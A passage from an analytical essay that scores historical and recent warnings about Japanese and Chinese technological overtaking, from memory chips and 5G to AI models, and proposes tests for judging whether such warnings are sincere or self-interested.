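- Courts could no longer treat joint research as automatically illegal. They had to weigh its effects on competition.
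- If the partners registered their venture with the government and still broke the law, they owed only the actual losses, plus interest and legal costs.

The protection did not cover agreements on prices or sales that the research didn't require.

Senator Dennis DeConcini told colleagues that Japanese law let companies do joint research in computers, robots and lasers. The House passed its version of the bill by 417 votes to 0 and the Senate by 97 to 0, according to Wright's *The National Cooperative Research Act of 1984*. The race argument has had no comparable success against AI rules, probably in part because the people making it have asked for much more. The 1984 act removed a specific penalty for a specific activity and kept the ban on price-fixing, while the failed 2025 moratorium would have covered state AI laws of every kind.

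Companies registered more than 200 joint research ventures between 1984 and 1990, according to *Antitrust and Competitiveness in a Global Economy*. Some of them would have worked together anyway, as MCC's members had before the 1984 act passed. When Congress extended the act to joint production in 1993, it conceded that companies "may have been mistakenly" afraid of the old law. The 1984 act probably did more to reassure cautious lawyers than to remove a real obstacle. The reassurance was still useful, and the act's narrow scope kept the risk to competition low.

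### Memory chips

The warning about memory chips was much better supported. Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) chips hold the data that a computer is working on. Intel sold the first successful one in 1970, and American companies still had roughly 70% of the world DRAM market in 1978. By 1986 their share was around 20%, and Japanese companies had about three-quarters. Japan also passed the United States in total chip sales that year. By 1988 Japanese companies had about half the world market for all chips, and American companies had about 37%.

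Japanese companies did this mainly by making a known product better and more cheaply. Between 1976 and 1980 MITI and five companies ran a joint research programme on dense chips. The companies built large factories with loans from Japanese banks that were willing to wait for returns, and kept investing when demand fell. In 1980 Hewlett-Packard, a buyer of memory chips, announced that the American ones it tested failed several times as often as the Japanese ones. Anyone warning then that Japan was catching up could cite those tests, whereas Feigenbaum and McCorduck were warning about machines that nobody had built.

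DRAM prices collapsed in 1985, and Intel stopped making the chips. Texas Instruments and Micron were soon the only large American companies still selling them. The American industry accused its Japanese rivals of "dumping" (selling abroad below cost or below the price at home). In September 1986 Japan signed an agreement with the United States to stop the dumping. In a side letter, Japan accepted an expectation that foreign companies would have 20% of its chip market within five years, about twice their share at the time. Reagan judged that Japan was not complying and in April 1987 put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods.

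The agreement raised memory prices, which helped the two remaining American producers but hurt the much larger number of American companies that bought chips to build computers. Japanese producers also earned more on each chip, as did Samsung of South Korea, which was just entering the market. Foreign companies reached the 20% share of Japan's market at the end of 1992, about a year late.

In 1987 fourteen American companies founded SEMATECH, a consortium to improve chip manufacturing. The Pentagon gave it about $100 million a year, which the members matched. Federal funding totaled more than $800 million by the time it ended in 1996. SEMATECH first planned to develop complete manufacturing processes, but its members didn't want to share their best methods, so it turned to helping their American equipment suppliers. Those suppliers regained the lead over Japanese competitors in the early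 1990s, although SEMATECH failed to save GCA, a maker of the machines that print circuits on chips. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow estimated in 1996 that membership led companies to cut their own research spending by about 9%. This suggests that SEMATECH reduced duplicated work, but it doesn't show that the country did more research overall.

American companies overtook Japanese ones in total chip sales in 1993 and had about half the world market by 1997. Policy can explain only part of this recovery. If the trade agreement and SEMATECH had been the main causes, American memory makers should have recovered too, since both were largely responses to their decline. But American companies never regained their old position in DRAM. Micron, the most successful of those that stayed in the DRAM business, left SEMATECH in 1992.

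Most of the growth came from microprocessors, the chips that carry out a computer's instructions. IBM had chosen Intel's design for its personal computer in 1981, and other manufacturers copied the IBM machine. Software written for these computers needed Intel-compatible chips, so Japanese companies could not win the market just by making a cheaper processor. Intel became the world's largest chip company in 1992, seven years after it left the memory chip business.

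Japan's share also fell for reasons that had little to do with U.S. policy. Samsung built large factories and invested through downturns, as Japanese memory makers had done to take market share from American ones, and it became the largest DRAM producer in the early 1990s. The yen roughly doubled against the dollar between 1985 and 1988, which made Japanese exports more expensive. After Japan's property and stock markets crashed at the start of the 1990s, its electronics companies had less money for new factories.

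The market-access target probably made some difference. Japan bought between a third and two-fifths of the world's chips, so an extra ten points of its market equaled three or four points of the world market. American companies gained about 13 points of the world market between 1988 and 1997. The target could account for up to about a quarter of that recovery, but probably less, because Japanese computer makers would have needed more American microprocessors anyway. SEMATECH's contribution is harder to estimate. It may have kept some equipment suppliers in business, and American chip factories benefited from having them nearby.

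The people who warned about memory chips were right that Japan could and would overtake American producers, but many of them misjudged the consequences. They believed that companies learned to make every other chip by making memory, so they expected the loss of memory production to bring down the rest of the American chip industry and eventually the computer makers. Intel's history is strong evidence against this. The loss was still serious for the workers and towns that depended on memory factories, and it left the American armed forces more dependent on foreign suppliers.

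### Supercomputers

Japan ran a separate project in the 1980s to build faster supercomputers, the large machines that scientists and weapons designers use for numerical calculations. According to *Fifth Generation Supercomputers*, the American companies Cray Research and Control Data dominated a world market of about 60 machines a year in April 1985. Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC had just entered it with computers of roughly equal ability. The report concluded that the government would have to support or protect the leading American companies if they could not make a profit.

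The US government eventually did protect Cray. In 1996 a federally funded climate research centre chose an NEC supercomputer, and Cray accused NEC of dumping. The government imposed a 454% duty on NEC's machines in 1997, and the centre had to do without the computer it had judged best for its work. Japanese machines held first place in the TOP500 ranking for much of the period from late 1993 to 1996, so the 1985 warning was partly right, but American companies still sold most of the world's supercomputers.

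The greatest alarm came in 2002, when NEC's Earth Simulator began running climate and earthquake models in Yokohama. It performed almost 36 trillion calculations a second on the standard test, nearly five times as many as the fastest American machine. Jack Dongarra, who helps compile the TOP500 list of supercomputers, called it a "Computenik", after Sputnik. Congress responded in November 2004 with a law authorising more money for supercomputer research.

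IBM's Blue Gene/L had taken first place that same month, before the law could have had any effect. IBM had announced the Blue Gene programme in 1999, so the shock of 2002 did not start it either. The Earth Simulator gave Japan a real lead, but the lead lasted less than three years, and the United States lost little beyond prestige and some opportunities in climate science. NEC had built the machine from specialised processors that suited weather models. American laboratories had mostly chosen large numbers of cheaper, ordinary processors, an approach that later became standard for supercomputers.

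### Catching up and leading

| Warning | Rival's current position | Overtaking | Cost | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fifth Generation, 1983 | Right about the plan, too high on its prospects | False alarm: dominance expected by the mid-1990s, no product adopted | Untested | Strategic Computing missed its main goal but had useful by-products; antitrust change was cheap and modestly useful |
| Memory chips, about 1980–87 | Right, and buyers' tests confirmed it | Hit: Japan had about three-quarters of DRAM by 1986 | Real for memory makers, exaggerated for the whole industry | Helped somewhat, but microprocessors mattered more |
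| Supercomputers, 1985 | Right: Japanese machines were roughly equal | Partial hit: several spells in first place, but not most sales | Small | The 1997 duty protected Cray at the expense of climate research |
| Earth Simulator, 2002 | Right: nearly five times as fast | Already happened, reversed in 2004 | Mostly prestige | Came too late to restore the lead |

Japan succeeded in memory chips and failed in intelligent computers because the two required different kinds of work. A memory maker in 1980 knew what the next product would be, because each generation held four times as much data as the last. It could win by making fewer defective chips and building factories sooner, and planning, cheap capital and cooperation between companies helped it do both. ICOT had to guess what computers would be used for in ten years, and the same steady planning committed it to a guess that proved wrong.

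A country that is good at catching up can therefore overtake the leader if the product keeps improving along a known path, but it is much less likely to take the lead where the next step requires a discovery. The strength of warnings about Chinese AI depends partly on how AI models improve. If better models come mainly from applying known methods with more chips and electricity, a follower with enough of both could pass the leader, as Japan did in memory chips. If better models depend on new ideas, a national plan and a large budget are much weaker evidence that China will overtake the leader, as they were for Japan in 1983.

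## Warnings about China, from 5G to AI

China has overtaken the United States in solar panels, batteries and electric cars, mostly before senior Americans warned that it would. The more prominent warnings, about 5G mobile networks and AI, have a poorer record so far. Many of them included dates, which makes them easier to check, although some of those dates are still in the future.

### 5G

Phone companies began switching on 5G networks in late 2018. 5G can carry far more data than 4G, but its fastest signals fade over short distances, so carriers need many small antennas on lampposts and utility poles. American carriers complained that cities charged too much for the poles and could take a year or more to approve an antenna.

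In April 2018 CTIA, the American wireless industry's trade group, warned that China was narrowly ahead in 5G readiness, with South Korea second and the United States third (*The Global Race to 5G*, 2018). The report forecast that 5G would bring 3 million jobs and $500 billion in growth, and it asked for more radio spectrum and federal limits on local rules. CTIA's president said the United States would "not get a second chance" to win (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *CTIA Commissioned Study Finds China Ahead of South Korea and U.S*, 2018). That August, Deloitte wrote that first adopters could keep "more than a decade of competitive advantage" (IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Deloitte*, 2018).

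The historical evidence for such an advantage was thin. CTIA argued that Europe had lost its phone industry because it was late to 4G, but Nokia's main problem was the iPhone, whose first model, released in 2007, ran on a 2G network. Pressman (2018), in *How Real Is the Race to 5G?*, pointed out that America's lead in 4G had not stopped China from producing rivals to Google and Uber. He also thought the companies might be playing to the Trump White House's fears to get local rules cut. They didn't want the government too alarmed, however, because national security staff had proposed a federal 5G network that February, and the carriers strongly opposed it.

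The industry got most of what it wanted. In September 2018 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) limited local fees to a city's reasonable costs and presumed that $270 a year per antenna was acceptable. It also gave cities 60 days to decide on an antenna on an existing structure and 90 days for one on a new pole. The FCC's *Action Removes Regulatory Barriers to Infrastructure Investment* (2018) presented the order as part of "ensuring that the United States wins the global race to 5G". Jessica Rosenworcel, a commissioner who opposed it, objected that no carrier had told Wall Street it would change its rural spending as a result (Community Networks' *FCC Stomps on Local Control in Latest Small Cell Decision*). An appeals court upheld the order in 2020 except for parts of its limits on local rules about appearance (Browne, Galloway and Seiver's *Ninth Circuit Upholds FCC's 2018 Small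 Cell, Local Moratoria, and One-Touch Make-Ready*, 2020).

This order is the clearest case of the race argument being used successfully to override local rules. It needed only a commission vote, whereas the later attempts to override state AI laws needed Congress to act. The order was also much narrower, and cities could still charge more if they showed higher costs.

In April 2019, CTIA (2019) ranked the United States in a tie with China for first place and asked for still more spectrum. The FCC's order had been in force for less than three months, too little time to build many antennas. The ranking counted countries' policies as well as their networks, so the United States could rise partly by adopting the policies CTIA recommended.

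American carriers launched 5G for smartphones in April 2019, about seven months before Chinese carriers did. China then built a much larger network, with 5.15 million base stations and 1.3 billion 5G phone subscriptions by July 2026, according to Xinhua's *China's 5G mobile subscriptions top 70 pct of total* (2026). But 5G use is at least as widespread in America. Ericsson (2026) found that 5G accounted for 79% of mobile subscriptions in North America at the end of 2025, compared with 60% in North East Asia. The warning was right about the size of China's network but wrong to suggest that Americans would have to do without 5G.

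The worry about equipment was better founded. Huawei is the largest maker of the radio equipment in mobile networks, and none of the five companies that share 96% of the market is American (Fierce Network's *RAN market growth continues in 2Q 2026, says Dell'Oro Group* (2026)). Huawei benefited from a protected home market. Beijing reportedly told Chinese carriers to reserve more than 90% of their 5G equipment purchases for Huawei and ZTE, according to Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*. The United States had lost its own big suppliers well before 5G, when Lucent merged with the French company Alcatel in 2006 and Motorola sold most of its network business in 2011. The FCC's order made it cheaper to put equipment on lampposts, but that could not bring those suppliers back. It mainly helped American carriers install Swedish, Finnish and South Korean equipment faster.

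Economists have found little sign of the economic gains promised from 5G. Ford (2025), in *The 5G Promise Falls Short of Reality*, compared about 2,900 American counties before and after the rollout, adjusting for carriers building first in places that were already growing. He found no measurable effect on jobs, wages, business numbers, personal income or GDP. Without adjustment, full 5G coverage appeared to raise employment by 7%, but those counties had shown a similar apparent effect before 5G arrived.

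Ford's study can't rule out a modest gain, because his employment estimate is statistically compatible with anything from a 2% loss to a gain of about 2.6%. CTIA's 3 million jobs would be roughly 2% of American employment, which is within that range. The pandemic also fell between the two periods he compared. BCG, working with the chipmaker Qualcomm, estimates that applications using 5G have already had more than $1 trillion of economic impact worldwide. But Qualcomm profits from 5G, and the estimate doesn't show how much of that impact would have happened on 4G. The county results are stronger evidence against Deloitte's claim that early adopters pull ahead, since the counties that got 5G first did not noticeably do so.

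### Supercomputers

China first led the TOP500 supercomputer ranking in 2010 and held first place on all ten lists from June 2013 to November 2017. In 2016, specialists at a meeting held by the National Security Agency and the Department of Energy thought it extremely likely that the United States would lose its leadership in high-performance computing. Many expected China to be ahead as early as 2020.

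The forecast was wrong by the public list, where an American machine took first place in 2018 and a Japanese one in 2020. But outsiders believe that two Chinese machines passed an exaflop, a billion billion calculations a second, in 2021, a year before the first American machine did so on the list. China never submitted its two machines, and The Express Tribune (2026) reports that it stopped submitting systems altogether in 2023, after years of American export controls.

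China returned in June 2026 with LineShine, a machine in Shenzhen built around custom processors. It ran at about 2.2 exaflops, more than 20% faster than the best American entry, according to TOP500 (2026), and it was still first in November. The lead is weak evidence of China's standing in AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told reporters that LineShine "would not crack the top five" if the big cloud companies submitted their systems.

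The number of machines on the list is no better a measure. China had 228 in November 2019, almost twice as many as the United States, but only 30 in June 2026, against 162 American ones (Institute of Physics Belgrade's *TOP500 June 2026* (2026)). China's count fell mostly because it stopped submitting machines. The specialists of 2016 may have been off by only a year, but nobody can confirm that from a voluntary ranking. American companies still took the lead in large language models soon after China's long spell in first place.

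### Solar panels, batteries and electric cars

China became the largest producer of solar cells in 2007 or 2008, depending on the count, but in February 2009 President Obama told Congress that the United States had fallen behind Germany and Japan in making solar technology. When his energy secretary, Steven Chu, called China's progress in clean energy a "Sputnik moment" in November 2010, China was already making about half the world's solar cells. By 2022 China had more than 80% of the world's manufacturing capacity at every main stage of making a solar panel, according to the International Energy Agency.

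American officials worried about batteries earlier, but they focused on Korea rather than China. In the same 2009 speech, Obama complained that American plug-in cars would run on batteries made in Korea. His administration then gave $2.4 billion in grants for batteries and electric vehicles. In July 2010 he predicted that the United States would have up to 40% of the world's capacity for advanced car batteries within five years. One of the largest grant recipients, A123 Systems, went bankrupt in 2012, and a Chinese company bought most of it. China now makes about three-quarters of the world's lithium-ion batteries.

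Many Americans dismissed the danger of Chinese competition in electric cars. In a 2011 interview, Elon Musk laughed when asked about the Chinese carmaker BYD as a competitor to Tesla. BYD sold more battery-powered cars than Tesla in the last quarter of 2023 and in all of 2025. In January 2024, Musk said that without trade barriers, Chinese carmakers would "demolish" most of their rivals.

If a warning counts only when a senior official or national commission gives it before China takes the lead, solar panels are a miss. Batteries are half a hit, since officials expected Asia to lead but did not expect China to. Electric cars are a miss for most of the 2010s. American trade officials named them as a target of Chinese industrial policy in 2018, when China was already the largest producer, though it exported few.

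Some warnings from outside government were more accurate. In November 2009 two American think tanks, the Breakthrough Institute and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, wrote that China, Japan and South Korea had already passed the United States in making nearly every clean-energy technology. They expected the three governments to outspend the US government three to one over the next five years. In 2010 Andy Grove, who had helped lead Intel out of the memory chip business, argued that the United States had fallen behind in batteries when it stopped making consumer electronics. Companies in Asia had learned to make batteries for gadgets, then for laptops, and were ready to make them for cars. Grove was largely right about batteries, though the similar fear that losing memory chips would bring down the rest of the chip industry had been exaggerated.

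These industries also support the idea that a follower can overtake the leader when a product improves along a known path. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total number ever made, so the country that builds the most panels gains experience fastest. Electric cars are a partial exception, because China did not catch up in petrol engines first. Wan Gang, an engineer who later became science minister, argued for electric cars around 2000 partly because foreign companies did not have a long lead in them.

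Being overtaken has done real harm, and not only through lost factories. Rhodium Group warns that China's control of batteries and of the magnets used in electric motors would let it disrupt manufacturing in other countries. Few of the officials who worried about jobs in 2009 mentioned this danger. In October 2025 Beijing announced that exporters anywhere would need its permission to ship some products containing as little as 0.1% of certain Chinese rare earths. It then delayed the rule for a year under a truce with Washington.

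### Forecasts of Chinese leadership in AI

The best-known forecast comes from Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company. In November 2017 he told a Washington audience that by 2020 the Chinese "will have caught up", by 2025 they would be "better than us", and by 2030 they would dominate the industry. Defense One turned this into his own prediction in its headline, *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017).

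The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that Schmidt was summarising China's national AI plan and immediately attributed the statement to the Chinese government. He also overstated the plan's ambition, since it called for major breakthroughs by 2025, not superiority over the United States. When an audience member asked for his own view, he said the American lead would continue for five years, after which "we'll kind of be at the same level, possibly."

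The famous version has failed twice as a forecast. OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, when no Chinese laboratory had a comparable language model, and Chinese models were still months behind at the end of 2025. The 2030 date has not arrived. Schmidt's own forecast was more accurate. The American lead lasted five years, as he predicted, but parity did not follow. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Baidu did not present its rival chatbot until the following March. Schmidt had said only that parity would "possibly" follow, so this was a small error. He recommended more money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, which would have been useful whether or not China caught up.

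Kai-Fu Lee, who had run Google's Chinese business and now invested in Chinese start-ups, published *AI Superpowers* in 2018. He argued that AI had moved from an age of discovery to an age of implementation, in which plentiful data, hard-working entrepreneurs and many competent engineers would matter more than a few brilliant researchers. He divided AI into four "waves" and estimated how capability would be split between the two countries in five years:

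| Wave | China's share in 2018 | Lee's forecast for 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Internet AI, such as recommendations | 50% | 60% |
| Business AI, such as loan decisions | 10% | 30% |
| Perception AI, such as face recognition | 60% | 80% |
| Autonomous AI, such as driverless cars | 10% | 50% |

Nobody measures shares of capability, so these forecasts can only be checked roughly. China did lead in face recognition, and by 2023 both Baidu and the American company Waymo were running driverless taxis. Lee's larger mistake was thinking that the important discoveries were over. In 2017, Google researchers had already published the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Large language models fit none of his waves well, and they made the United States the clear leader again.

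In March 2019, researchers at the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle counted AI papers, extended the trends, and projected that China would pass the United States in the most-cited 10% of papers in 2020 and in the top 1% by 2025. The first projection was about right. The second is still uncertain, because citations take years to build up. Stanford's much narrower list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2023 had 50 from the United States and 34 from China, whose share has since grown. The Allen Institute's forecast was probably the most accurate of the early ones, and it used a precise measure. But it was of little help in predicting which country would have the best models, which American companies still made.

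Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's first chief software officer, told the Financial Times in October 2021 that the contest was "already over". He said the United States had "no competing fighting chance against China in 15 to 20 years", and blamed slow officials, debates over AI ethics and Google's reluctance to work with the Pentagon. He later wrote that he had meant the country would lose if it did not change. His claim that the contest was already over was wrong about AI in 2021, and ChatGPT came out 13 months later. The 15 to 20 years in his forecast end between 2036 and 2041. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence was more cautious that year, warning that China could surpass the United States in AI within a decade if trends did not change.

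When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", and Alexandr Wang of Scale AI said DeepSeek's model was roughly on par with the best American ones. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day because investors feared that efficient models would need fewer chips. Unlike Sputnik, which was the first satellite, R1 followed OpenAI's first reasoning model by four months. Dario Amodei gave a better estimate that week, writing that the model underneath R1 performed close to American models seven to ten months older. The investors were wrong too, at least about Nvidia, which was worth more than $5 trillion by October.

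On 5 November 2025 Jensen Huang told the Financial Times that "China is going to win the AI race", citing cheap Chinese electricity and American state regulations. Within hours, Nvidia published a softer statement in which he said China was "nanoseconds behind". The next day Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking, which was nearly seven months behind by Epoch AI's index. Huang gave no date for a Chinese win and no measure of winning, so that prediction can't yet be scored.

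### Forecasts that China would stay years behind

People who played down the threat also made mistakes. *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership*, published by CNAS in December 2017, described how some people in the military and Silicon Valley had scoffed at China's plan. China went on to become the only serious rival to the United States.

Later estimates were more specific. In June 2023 Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding wrote in Foreign Affairs that most Chinese language models were at least two or three years behind, and that regulation would not cause America to lose its lead. Joe Tsai, Alibaba's chairman, put the gap at about two years in April 2024. A month later Schmidt put it at two or three years, which he called "an eternity" in his world. By December he was saying China had caught up remarkably in six months.

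All of these estimates overstated the American lead, which has been at most about 14 months since 2023. The forecasters were right that the United States was ahead, as Rhodium Group notes that every model to advance the frontier since 2023 was American. But anyone who relied on their figures would have thought a six-month halt much safer than it was.

### Ding's argument about diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks most of these forecasts measure the wrong thing. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he contrasts two explanations of how new technology changes the balance of power. The familiar explanation is that a country gains power by inventing the key products of a new industry, dominating it early and collecting the profits. Ding argues that the greatest gains come from general-purpose technologies such as electricity, and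 go to the country that spreads them through its whole economy. Spreading them takes decades and requires many ordinary engineers and close links between universities and industry.

Ding tests the two explanations on three industrial revolutions. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led the world in synthetic dyes and other chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because it spread machine tools and standardised parts across many industries. In the late twentieth century, Japan led in memory chips and consumer electronics, while American businesses made wider use of computers. Forecasters who judged countries by the most exciting new industry would have picked the wrong one both times.

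He has also argued that China is better at inventing than at spreading inventions. On measures from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, he found that China ranked about 14th on average for innovation and 47th for diffusion. If he is right, many warnings were too alarming, because they relied on papers, patents and leading companies. But Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, told Transformer that diffusion suits China because it has a strong industrial base, plenty of data from particular sectors and "mid-level talent". Ding's figures also predate China's AI+ plan. Rhodium Group found that Chinese models accounted for 41% of downloads in 2025 from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, and American models for 31%. Those figures don't show whether the models made factories more productive.

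If Ding is right, the United States could keep inventing better AI while China used it more widely, so a false alarm about who has the best model is little reassurance. Warnings that proved correct would also matter less, because China's success in solar panels and electric cars would resemble Germany's in dyes, which was very profitable for the industry but not enough to make Germany the leading power. The main exception is a product that other countries can't do without, such as magnets, because a government can withhold it.

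Ding's evidence comes from only three periods, and the technologies in them did not improve themselves. If AI gives its first owner a decisive strategic advantage within months, there won't be decades for it to spread. Otherwise, nobody will be able to check the most important forecasts soon. For example, the first public power stations opened in 1882, but electricity did not transform the productivity of American factories until the 1920s.

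The table scores the forecasts as of December 2026.

| Forecast | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5G, 2018: China ahead, with lasting gains for first adopters | China built a far larger network, but Americans use 5G at least as widely | Hit on size; no sign of the prize. **Deloitte's decade has not ended** |
| Supercomputers, 2016: China ahead as early as 2020 | Not on the public list, but possibly in secret by 2021 | Unresolved |
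| Solar panels, 2009–10: the United States is falling behind | China had already overtaken | Miss |
| Batteries, 2009: Korea will supply American cars | China took about three-quarters of production | Half a hit: right region, wrong country |
| Batteries, 2010: up to 40% of world capacity in America by 2015 | China took the lead instead | Wrong, too optimistic |
| Electric cars, before about 2018: few official warnings | BYD passed Tesla | Miss |
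| Schmidt's summary of China's plan, 2017: parity by 2020, superiority by 2025, dominance by 2030 | American models stayed ahead | Two false alarms. **2030 has not arrived** |
| Schmidt's own forecast, 2017: American lead until 2022, then possibly parity | The lead lasted, without parity | Mostly right |
| Lee, 2018: China gains in all four waves by 2023 | Gains in face recognition and driverless cars; language models left out | Mixed |
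| Allen Institute, 2019: China leads the top 10% of papers in 2020 and the top 1% by 2025 | The first happened at about the right time | Hit, then unresolved |
| National Security Commission, 2021: China could lead within a decade | American models still lead | **2031 has not arrived** |
| Chaillan, 2021: already over, and no chance in 15 to 20 years | American models led the following year | Wrong about 2021. **2036–41 has not arrived** |
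| Toner and co-authors, Tsai and Schmidt, 2023–24: China two or more years behind | The lag was at most about 14 months | Right about the leader, wrong about the gap |
| Wang, 2025: DeepSeek roughly level | Several months behind | Too high |
| Amodei, 2025: DeepSeek seven to ten months behind | Close to the average lag since 2023 | Right |
| Huang, 2025: China will win | American models still lead | **No date, so not yet possible to score** |

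## How to tell a sincere warning from a strategic one

It is too early to know whether Jensen Huang's prediction that China will win the AI race is correct, but people can still ask whether he believed it or was using it cynically. The answer doesn't depend on whether the prediction comes true.

| | The speaker believed it | The speaker did not believe it |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | Andy Grove on batteries, 2010 | Possibly Mark Zuckerberg on Chinese competitors, 2018 |
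| Mistaken | Arthur Compton on a German bomb, 1942 | "Curveball" on Iraqi weapons, about 2000 |

Grove had stepped down as Intel's chairman five years earlier and had no obvious stake in batteries. Compton's forecast helped his own project, but other scientists shared his fear, since Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project once he learned that Germany was not building a bomb.

A warning can start as a lie and reach the public through sincere people. Rafid al-Janabi, an Iraqi engineer code-named Curveball, told German intelligence that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. Colin Powell, the American secretary of state, repeated the claim to the United Nations in 2003, apparently believing it. In 2011 al-Janabi admitted to The Guardian that he had invented the story to help bring down Saddam Hussein.

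It is hard to find true warnings from people who didn't believe them, because the speakers have no reason to admit it. Mark Zuckerberg's warning to senators about Chinese technology companies may be one. Two years earlier, he jogged around Tiananmen Square, which Transformer calls a stunt to court the Chinese government. Three months after the hearing, Facebook tried to open a subsidiary in Hangzhou. TikTok's rise later showed that he was right about the competition. He may also have believed the warning, since a company can fear Chinese rivals while wanting Chinese customers.

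### What self-interest changes

A speaker's word alone is weaker evidence when the speaker gains from the warning, because they may give it whether or not the danger is real. The warning can still be true, and many of the people who know most about Chinese chips and models work for companies with a stake in the answer. Suppose China has a 20% chance of overtaking the US, and a speaker would warn of it 90% of the time if it were going to happen and 80% of the time if it weren't. Hearing the warning raises the chance only to 22%.

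A speaker's self-interest is no reason to discount evidence that other people can check. Hewlett-Packard announced in 1980 that Japanese memory chips failed less often than American ones. It stood to gain from pressing its American suppliers to improve, but those suppliers could run the same tests.

In November 2025, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang complained that American states might produce 50 new regulations, according to Axios' *Nvidia CEO says China on track "to win the AI race"* (2025). A month later he said Nvidia was "generations ahead" of China in AI chips, though he warned against assuming that China can't manufacture (Fortune, 2025). These statements are compatible, because the first was about energy and regulation and the second about chips. But both help Nvidia, the first in Washington and the second by reassuring customers and investors. Nolan (2025) points out that Huang may have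 a vested interest but isn't the only one saying China may be catching up. That agreement is useful evidence only if the others reached their view independently.

### Threat inflation and its causes

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation as an attempt by elites to create concern that "goes beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify." Their book is largely about how the George W. Bush administration won support for invading Iraq. They acknowledge that many scholars find the definition imperfect. One difficulty is that an estimate that looks absurd in hindsight may have been plausible at the time.

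People can inflate a threat without lying. A chapter on the subject from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, gives the example of warning people on a New Hampshire beginners' ski slope about avalanches by telling them about skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories are true, but they leave out how unlikely an avalanche is in New Hampshire.

In *Myths of Empire* (1991), the political scientist Jack Snyder argues that inflated threats came from interest groups. Industries, armed forces and government ministries each wanted part of an expansionist policy, so they traded support and justified the combined policy as necessary for national survival. They were hard to contradict because they had better information than the public, and they often came to believe their own arguments.

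Nvidia has an information advantage on chip smuggling because it knows its customers better than Congress does. Its CEO, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chips being diverted. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate in *No Red Flags* that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. At about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including cooling and other equipment, that would be roughly a million chips. Their firm sells its data, so outsiders can't easily check this estimate either.

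Groups with competing interests can correct each other's exaggerations. In the Cato chapter's example, if the army exaggerates an enemy's strength to get money for soldiers, the air force may correct the claim to protect its own budget. Nvidia and Anthropic do the same on chip sales, where each has a reason to look for flaws in the other's case. But no large AI company has much to gain from telling Washington that AI matters less than officials think, so industry does less to correct that part of the race argument.

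Thrall and Cramer list electoral, bureaucratic and personal incentives for politicians and officials to promote threats. The American system also gives opponents many chances to stop a policy, and a sense of crisis can help overcome their resistance. According to the Cato chapter, such alarms rarely work, and people whose alarms fail tend to raise them more loudly. Trump's second attempt to override state AI laws, four months after the Senate's 99–1 vote, fits this pattern. A fear appeal can also concern a real danger. Rosenberg's *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (2025) uses both climate change and China as examples.

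Ordinary errors of judgement can also make threats look larger than they are. Kahneman and Renshon (2009), in *Hawkish Biases*, argue that most known biases make people more suspicious and less willing to compromise in a conflict. They describe a 1967 experiment in which people read essays for or against Fidel Castro and guessed what the writers really thought. Even readers who knew that a writer had been assigned a side tended to think the writer believed it. People make the same mistake about rival countries when they explain a hostile act by the rival's character and overlook the pressures on it. An American might see the $47 billion that China committed to chips in 2024 as a bid for dominance and overlook the export controls that had given Beijing another reason to want its own chips. The experiment also suggests that audiences are too ready to assume a paid advocate believes what he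 or she argues.

Kahneman and Renshon say they can't prove that a bias caused any particular decision. Overconfidence, one of the biases they list, would also make Americans underestimate China, as many did with electric cars, so hawkish judgement is different from overrating a rival's technology.

Planning for the worst case is often sensible, especially when a mistake could be fatal. It becomes threat inflation when officials present the worst case as the likely one, as some did with the missile gap. Kahneman and Renshon expect people to do this particularly with a rival's intentions, which are harder to observe than its factories.

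People may also assume that a rival shares their aims. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* (The Wire China, 2025) that Americans have made this mistake about AGI. It can also lead people to underestimate a rival. American analysts predicted too late a date for the first Soviet atomic bomb, partly because they based their timetable on the Manhattan Project.

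### Seven tests

A reader can ask seven questions about a warning:

1. Is the claim dated and checkable? A speaker who doubts it has good reason to leave out the date.
2. Does the remedy fit the threat? It is suspicious if the speaker wanted the same remedy before the threat appeared.
3. Does the speaker accept remedies that cost them money?
4. Do private and public statements agree? Leaked memos, former employees and lobbying records can all help to answer this.
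5. Did the position change when the speaker's interest changed? If new evidence appeared at the same time, a change proves little.
6. Does the speaker revise after being wrong, and explain why?
7. Do disinterested experts agree? This is mainly a test of accuracy, but a speaker who keeps ignoring them probably has another motive.

The table applies these questions to four companies.

| Test | OpenAI | Meta | Nvidia | Anthropic |
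|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dated and checkable | Partly | No | No | Yes, with conditions |
| Remedy fits | Well for energy, poorly for copyright | Poorly | Only if winning means diffusion | Well for chip controls |
| Accepts costly remedies | Some | Little sign | Little sign | Yes, at modest cost |
| Private and public agree | Doubtful in 2017 | Disputed | Partly | Mostly, judging by one memo |
| Position survived a change of interest | No, but the evidence changed too | No | Not tested | Not tested on China; no on Gulf money |
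| Revises after being wrong | Unclear | Few checkable claims to revise | Softened a claim without new evidence | Not yet tested |
| Disinterested experts agree | Not in 2017 | Little sign | Divided | On the gap, but not on the stakes |

### OpenAI and Meta

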